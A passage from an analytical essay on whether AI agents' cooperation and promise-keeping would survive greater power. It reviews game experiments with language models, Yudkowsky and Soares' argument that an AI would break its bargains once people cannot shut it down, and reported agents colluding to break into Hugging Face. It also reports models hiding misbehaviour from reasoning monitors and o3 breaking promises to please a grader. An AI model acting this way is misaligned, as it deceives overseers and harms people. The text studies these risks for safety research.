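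The reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when their choice was public, and the other two models about 4 points more often. Both groups responded much more to the partner's reputation than to their own. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with partners of high reputation than with those of low reputation, and the other models 37 points more often.

In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more often against partners with the highest possible score than against those with the next highest. Jung and colleagues suggest that these models exploit the most trustworthy partners when their own reputation is safe. If so, the models treated a good reputation partly as a sign that a partner was easy to cheat. But the difference was small, and Jung and colleagues mention it only as an occasional deviation from the general pattern.

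The experiment makes a choice private only by telling the model that it is. A player who doubts a promise of anonymity may still protect a reputation, as some people seem to do in economic games. The promise may also have no effect on a model because such promises rarely matter in the text it learned from. So a model that cooperates in private may be acting as if the choice were public, or it may have a reason to cooperate that does not depend on an audience.

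### Stakes that should make no difference

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether language models play a game the same way when all its payoffs are scaled up. If every payoff becomes a thousand times larger, a selfish player should behave exactly as before. So should a player who gives the partner's payoff a fixed weight, because the player's loss and the partner's gain grow in the same proportion.

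Han and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20, each play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, and told them it would last ten rounds. They multiplied the payoffs by ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000, and gave the instructions in five languages. Over 10,000 games, changing only the scale of the payoffs substantially changed how often the models cooperated. Some cooperated more at scales where others cooperated less, and the effect also depended on the language.

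An agent that values following a rule might still respond to larger stakes. If breaking the rule is as bad to it as losing 5 units, it will follow the rule when it could gain 2 units by cheating, but not when it could gain 2,000. That would explain less cooperation at higher stakes, but not why the models moved in opposite directions.

Another result suggests that some of the behaviour did not come from a stable motive. Han and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. At larger payoff scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead cooperated more if told they were cooperative. The game described payoffs as penalties in a criminal interrogation, which may have confused the models about which choice was cooperative.

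Cooperation also changes from one version of a model to the next. In Affonso's experiments, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%. The developers have since released newer models, and results for earlier versions are a poor guide to how these will treat a partner who cannot respond.

### Players that have read about the game

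The people who played as kings had ancestors who lived for generations among others able to help or punish them. A language model has no such history. It first learns to predict human-written text, and developers then train it further, for instance by rewarding answers that a grader approves of. A model's cooperation in the last round is therefore not evidence that natural selection favours terminal concern. Sober and Wilson's argument about parents also gives no reason to expect such concern in a model, which has no offspring to look after.

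Human writing can still reflect some of what selection and culture produced in people. It contains many examples of kindness and loyalty, from which a model may learn to treat another player's welfare as a reason to help. It also contains game theory textbooks, so a model that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth may be calculating what serves its interests or following a strategy that appeared many times in its training text.

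Affonso's models saw neutral letters instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect", which makes the game a little harder to recognise. But the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the usual ones for a prisoner's dilemma, and several models named the game's standard strategies in their reasoning. Experimenters could learn more about how a model would use power over someone by giving it an unfamiliar situation, in which it has to work out for itself who would be harmed and that nobody could stop it.

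## Whether cooperation selected in AI agents would survive greater power

The developers of the language models in these experiments could retrain or withdraw them at any time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, that an AI would stop honouring its agreements once people lost that power. They imagine a young AI that cares nothing for people but could grow into a superintelligence, far more capable than any human. While people can still shut it down, it promises that if they let it grow, it will spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future they would find wonderful.

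Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break this bargain, for the following reasons:

1. People sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them because natural selection took a shortcut. The rewards of a good reputation lie far in the future, so selection had difficulty finding genes that make people keep only the promises that affect their reputation. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to produce.
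2. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI by making many small changes to its internal numbers, need not find the same shortcut. The AI will therefore probably not value keeping promises for its own sake.
3. Nobody will be able to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.
4. People cannot verify whether the young AI has really bound its later self, so it has no strategic reason to do so.

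If all four claims are true, the conclusion follows from the condition for continued help. An agent will not give up even a tiny amount to keep a promise if it loses nothing by refusing and values neither the promise nor the people it promised.

### Honour and how an AI might learn it

The claim that honour is a shortcut fits the simulations by Delton and colleagues, in which some agents inherited a tendency to help even when they believed they would never meet their partner again. Accepting it also means accepting that selection for repayment can produce a motive that continues after repayment stops.

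But the limits of natural selection may not be the only reason for honour. In the envelope game, Clara keeps the envelope closed because Tom would leave if she looked. She would still do better not to look, no matter how precisely selection could shape her. AI agents could face the same pressure if their partners could tell whether the agents were calculating.

Gradient descent strengthens whatever produced a high score, which may be an exact calculation or a rough habit. A language model trained on human writing also has many examples of honour to learn from, so training doesn't have to create it from nothing.

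Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI trained to talk like an honourable person might keep its agreements. They expect it to stop doing so as it becomes much more capable, much as an adult feels no obligation to keep a promise made at age four. If the AI still had some preference about promises, they think the best way to satisfy it would almost certainly not involve flourishing people, just as people now eat ice cream to satisfy tastes that evolved for other reasons. This is a prediction about minds that do not yet exist, and the behaviour of today's models is weak evidence for or against it.

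How long a learned rule lasts may depend on how thoroughly the agent learned it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model agents that repeatedly choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of these actions, and only the agents that chose it reproduce. Suppose it rewards the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the rest. If every agent in a lineage always chooses the task, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The lineage grows fastest when 80% of its agents choose the task and 20% follow the rule, even though this lowers each agent's average chance of reproducing from 80% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If training rewards only the task, selection favours agents that ignore the rule.

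The model also includes an agent that learns from a running count of what the environment has rewarded. Suppose the count starts at one for each action, and the environment then rewards conduct 98 times. The agent will break the rule 1% of the time. If the environment then rewards only the task, that rate would rise to 10% after ten rounds and 50% after 98. If conduct had been rewarded 998 times, it would take 998 rounds to reach 50%. An agent that forgets old experience loses the rule sooner.

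Brennan and colleagues also consider a built-in prohibition, which later experience cannot undo. Its drawback is that if the rule is mistaken, experience cannot correct it either.

### Promises that people cannot check

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people bargaining with an AI to someone deciding whether to buy a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should accept only if the chance that it works is above 80%. A clever salesman who can tell which customers understand cars will sell working ones to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. Similarly, an AI might keep its agreements with agents that can read its mind and break its agreements with people.

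Reading each other's minds can let agents cooperate even in a one-shot game. Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work wrote programs that could examine each other's source code. One, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code differs. Another program, PrudentBot, cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it but defects against some that would cooperate with anyone. People who released an AI without understanding it would be in a similar position to those exploitable programs, because the AI could have got what it wanted without being trustworthy.

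Verification matters less if the AI cares about people for their own sake, because it would then keep an unverified promise as readily as a verified one. People have good reason not to rely on a bargain they can't check, but their inability to check it is little evidence about whether the AI cares about them in this way. Better tools for examining AI systems would help only if they could show what the system would want after it became more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is much harder than finding out whether the system now believes it will keep its word.

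### Broken treaties

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people often stop acting honourably once they become much stronger than the other side. European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes and drove them from their land once the tribes could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, from the Europeans' point of view, this was the last round of the game. They feared no retaliation and had no spotless reputation to lose.

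These cases show that creatures capable of honour can betray those who have become too weak to punish them, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would require also counting the agreements that stronger parties kept. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in footnotes that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements, that some of the tribes still exist, and that many rulers have generously rewarded foreign supporters. Those who kept their word may have done so out of honour, or because it took little sacrifice or benefited them.

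The treaties are also a poor test of weak concern, because the colonists wanted the land and would have given up a great deal by leaving it alone. And a state's officials change, so those who broke a treaty may never have promised anything themselves. The comparison with AI would be weaker if an AI kept the same motives indefinitely, and stronger if it came to regard its early promises much as a new government regards its predecessor's.

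### Restraint among several powerful agents

One reply to this argument is that several superintelligences may exist and could come to leave one another alone. Fighting an equal wastes resources, so each may do better to share what is available or look for more elsewhere. Greater capability makes conflicts easier to avoid as well as to win, so it does not by itself make them more likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that superintelligences could cooperate with each other. For example, two of them might build a third that both trusted and gradually hand power to it. But this kind of restraint protects only those who can inflict losses large enough to deter an attack. Suppose that taking a resource is worth 10 to a powerful agent. If an equal could retaliate by imposing a loss of 30, any chance of retaliation greater than one in three would deter the agent. If people could impose a loss of only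 0.1, even certain retaliation would not deter it. The agent might also harm people without being hostile to them, by using their land or energy for something else.

People would be safer if one of the powerful agents defended them. It might do so because it cared about them, or because it distrusted anyone who broke promises to the weak. The comparison with the car salesman suggests that such distrust is less likely, however. If the other superintelligences can read an AI's mind and see that it keeps its agreements with anyone who can read it, they have little reason to worry when it deceives people who can't.

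### When helping takes almost nothing

Even very slight terminal concern might be enough for a superintelligence to help people, since it could do so while giving up very little. An agent that gives people's welfare a weight of *a* helps when *aB* ≥ *c*, where *B* is the people's gain and *c* is the agent's loss. Suppose the agent values resources as Glass's players did, with each extra unit worth less than the one before. If it gives up a millionth of its vast resources, it loses only about a millionth of a unit of value. If people gain 10 units of value, a weight of one ten-millionth is enough for the agent to help. But if every unit of resources were equally valuable to the agent, giving up a millionth of them could be an enormous loss, and it would need much stronger concern to help.

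The concern would also have to be for people's actual welfare. An agent that cared slightly about hearing people say they are happy could satisfy that preference more easily with recordings. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce distorted preferences of this kind, so they would question whether the AI had even a slight concern for people's welfare.

Competition could also eliminate slight concern for others. The Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two countries run by AI in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's every need. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and might eventually take over the first.

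How quickly this would happen depends on how much the more generous country spends and on how fast generations pass. If caring for people reduces its growth by one millionth per generation, its size relative to its rival halves in about 690,000 generations. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) suggests that several generations of AI could fit into a few minutes. At one generation a minute, the halving would take about sixteen months. If caring for people reduced growth by only a billionth per generation, the halving would take about 1,300 years at the same pace.

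### Why selection might favour AIs over people

Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between countries will select AI agents much as nature selects organisms. Agents differ, and developers copy the successful ones. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better and spread.

He expects reciprocity to protect people only while they have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and a much more capable AI might gain as little from cooperating with people. AIs could still benefit one another, so reciprocity might develop among them and leave people out. AI Safety Book adds that people may take much longer than AIs to return a favour. For example, an agent might give up 1 to earn a later favour worth 3, with a 0.9 chance of each further round taking place. If an AI returns the favour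 in the next round, its expected value is 2.7. If a person returns it ten rounds later, its expected value is only about 1.05, barely more than the 1 given up.

Selection through relatives would also favour helping AIs over helping people. Two copies of the same model share whatever makes them help, so Hamilton's rule favours help between them whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. The rule gives no such reason to help people, who, as Hendrycks remarks, are far more closely related to cows than to AIs. Group selection could have the same effect, since a group of only AIs would outcompete a mixed group unless the people in it contributed something.

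AI agents have already helped one another without benefiting themselves. Brennan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when about 1,200 agents were working on separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents turned a software registry they could all reach into a message board, and about 700 later took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found cases of such unrewarded help, and others in which agents refused to take part or held back. These findings do not establish how the agents acquired this behaviour, but they show that generosity among AIs can exist alongside harm to people.

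Some people hope that more intelligent AIs will work out for themselves how to be moral. Hendrycks argues that relying on this is safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs choose to act on them. An AI could instead conclude that it should maximise pleasure and replace people with AIs that feel more of it.

### Breeding AI like a domestic animal

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that it must therefore produce selfish agents. Dog breeding also meets those conditions, because dogs differ, their traits are heritable, and some leave more offspring than others. But people decide which dogs breed, and they have often chosen gentle and obedient ones and killed those that attacked people.

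Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, AI models have so far been domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. Competition between companies need not change this, because customers and regulators can make safety profitable. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than an aircraft and that engineers understand it less well.

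Boudry and Friederich also warn that domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. AIs would become feral if they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could then make such AIs dangerously selfish.

An AI that understood what its developers were selecting for might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But developers could also end up with an AI that behaves well only when watched, even if there was no selfishness to begin with. They choose which models to copy by the behaviour they see, so a model's unobserved behaviour could vary without affecting its chances of being copied.

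The domestication argument gives a good reason to doubt that selection among AIs must produce selfishness, but it applies only while people are in control. Dog breeders have never seen how a gentle dog would behave if it became far more capable than they were. Breeding for gentleness might produce real affection, fear of punishment or a habit of obedience, and only some of these would still restrain an animal that no longer needed its owner.

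### Which conditions would favour concern

Developers who wanted concern for others to outlast their control would first need some models to have that concern. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score depended only on an action's quality, but an unrelated trait became more common when researchers made it correlate with quality. The trait could not spread if no action displayed it.

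The researchers compared this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly it correlates with reproductive success. Suppose 10% of a population has a trait, and those with it leave 1.2 copies each while the others leave 1. In the next generation, 0.12/1.02, or about 11.8%, will have it, whether or not the trait caused their success. Concern for people could spread this way if responses that came from concern also tended to score well. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that training can evaluate only the motives a model tries out.

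Models of evolving preferences suggest that one condition favouring concern for others is that partners can see an agent's motives and respond to them. Developers could try to create this condition by checking an AI model's written reasoning and rewarding signs of concern. But Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it. The condition is met only if partners can see the agent's real motive, because an agent can change the signs of a motive without changing the motive itself.

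Assortment can favour concern even when nobody can see motives, but on its own it would make AIs care about other AIs with the same trait. Developers could create an artificial kind of relatedness between an AI and the people it serves by scoring it on its own result plus, say, half of what those people gain. An agent that gave people's gains half the weight of its own would then do very well, but so would an agent that cared only about the score.

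Developers could also test whether a model helps someone who can never repay it. But if they keep the models that pass, they are repaying the help themselves, so a model that wants their approval has as much reason to pass as one that cares about the person.

### Models that follow the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate these motives. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores the model's answers. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that follows the developers' intentions.

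Stating a preference in the instructions might not work, because models may recognise a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated an open conflict between what the grader and the users wanted as a test, and wrote its code the way the users wanted. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs about the grader by training two copies of each model on documents describing opposite preferences. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

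They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so anyone who saw only those results might have thought it honourable. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

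These results come from models without safety training, and the effect may not be general. In a course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 but did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

A reward-seeking model might want approval for its own sake, or only as a way to avoid modification or gain influence. Højmark and colleagues did not try to tell which. If the model wanted approval for its own sake, it might try to take control of the grading. If it wanted approval only as a means, it would have no reason to please the grader once the grader could no longer affect it. Neither motive would make it care about the person it had made a promise to.

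### Whether variety favours concern or reward-seeking

The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on more varied tasks, including some where the wrong goal leads to a low score. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this works against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can score well on every task.

More varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In a simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can likewise make reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very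 rare at the start.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts spread evenly over ten environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be reinforced by at most 1,000 attempts. With a thousand environments, that falls to ten. Reward-seeking could be reinforced by all 10,000 attempts in both cases. A reader of *Physics of RL* commented that this requires what the model learns in one environment to carry over to others.

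This seems to conflict with the result in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, where selection favoured agents that gave weight to their partner's payoff in a variety of games. The paper suggests that AI agents trained together might also develop such preferences if their training met the model's assumptions. The table compares those assumptions with the ones behind the predictions about reward-seeking.

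| | Other-regarding preferences | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| What decides success | Payoffs in games with other agents | A grader's score |
| Who responds to the agent's motive | Partners, who can see it | Nobody, because the grader sees only behaviour |
| What the general motive competes with | A separate fixed action for each game | A separate habit for each environment |
| Why variety helps the general motive | It avoids the penalty for storing many actions | Training strengthens it in every environment |

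In both cases, variety favours a general motive over many narrow rules, but which general motive spreads depends on the other assumptions. A self-interested agent in the model of preferences resembles a reward-seeker because it pursues exactly what selection rewards. Altruists do better than self-interested agents in that model only because partners can see their concern and respond to it. A grader that scores only behaviour cannot respond to concern itself, so variety alone gives little reason to expect concern rather than reward-seeking.

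Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that can lead a model to score as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting may help. Developers tell the model during training that a shortcut they would normally forbid is acceptable, so a model that wants to do what they intend can score almost as well as one that wants only the reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that the technique can still lead to undesirable behaviour in other situations.

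Developers could also keep some tests out of training and use them only to choose between finished models. Suppose that 10% of the candidates care about people, the rest seek reward, and the tests mislead the candidates about what the grader wants. If 95% of the candidates that care and 20% of the reward-seekers pass each test, about 35% of those that pass one test will care about people, as will about 71% of those that pass two independent tests. But if every reward-seeker recognises the first test and passes it, only about 9.5% of those that pass will care about people, slightly less than the original 10%.
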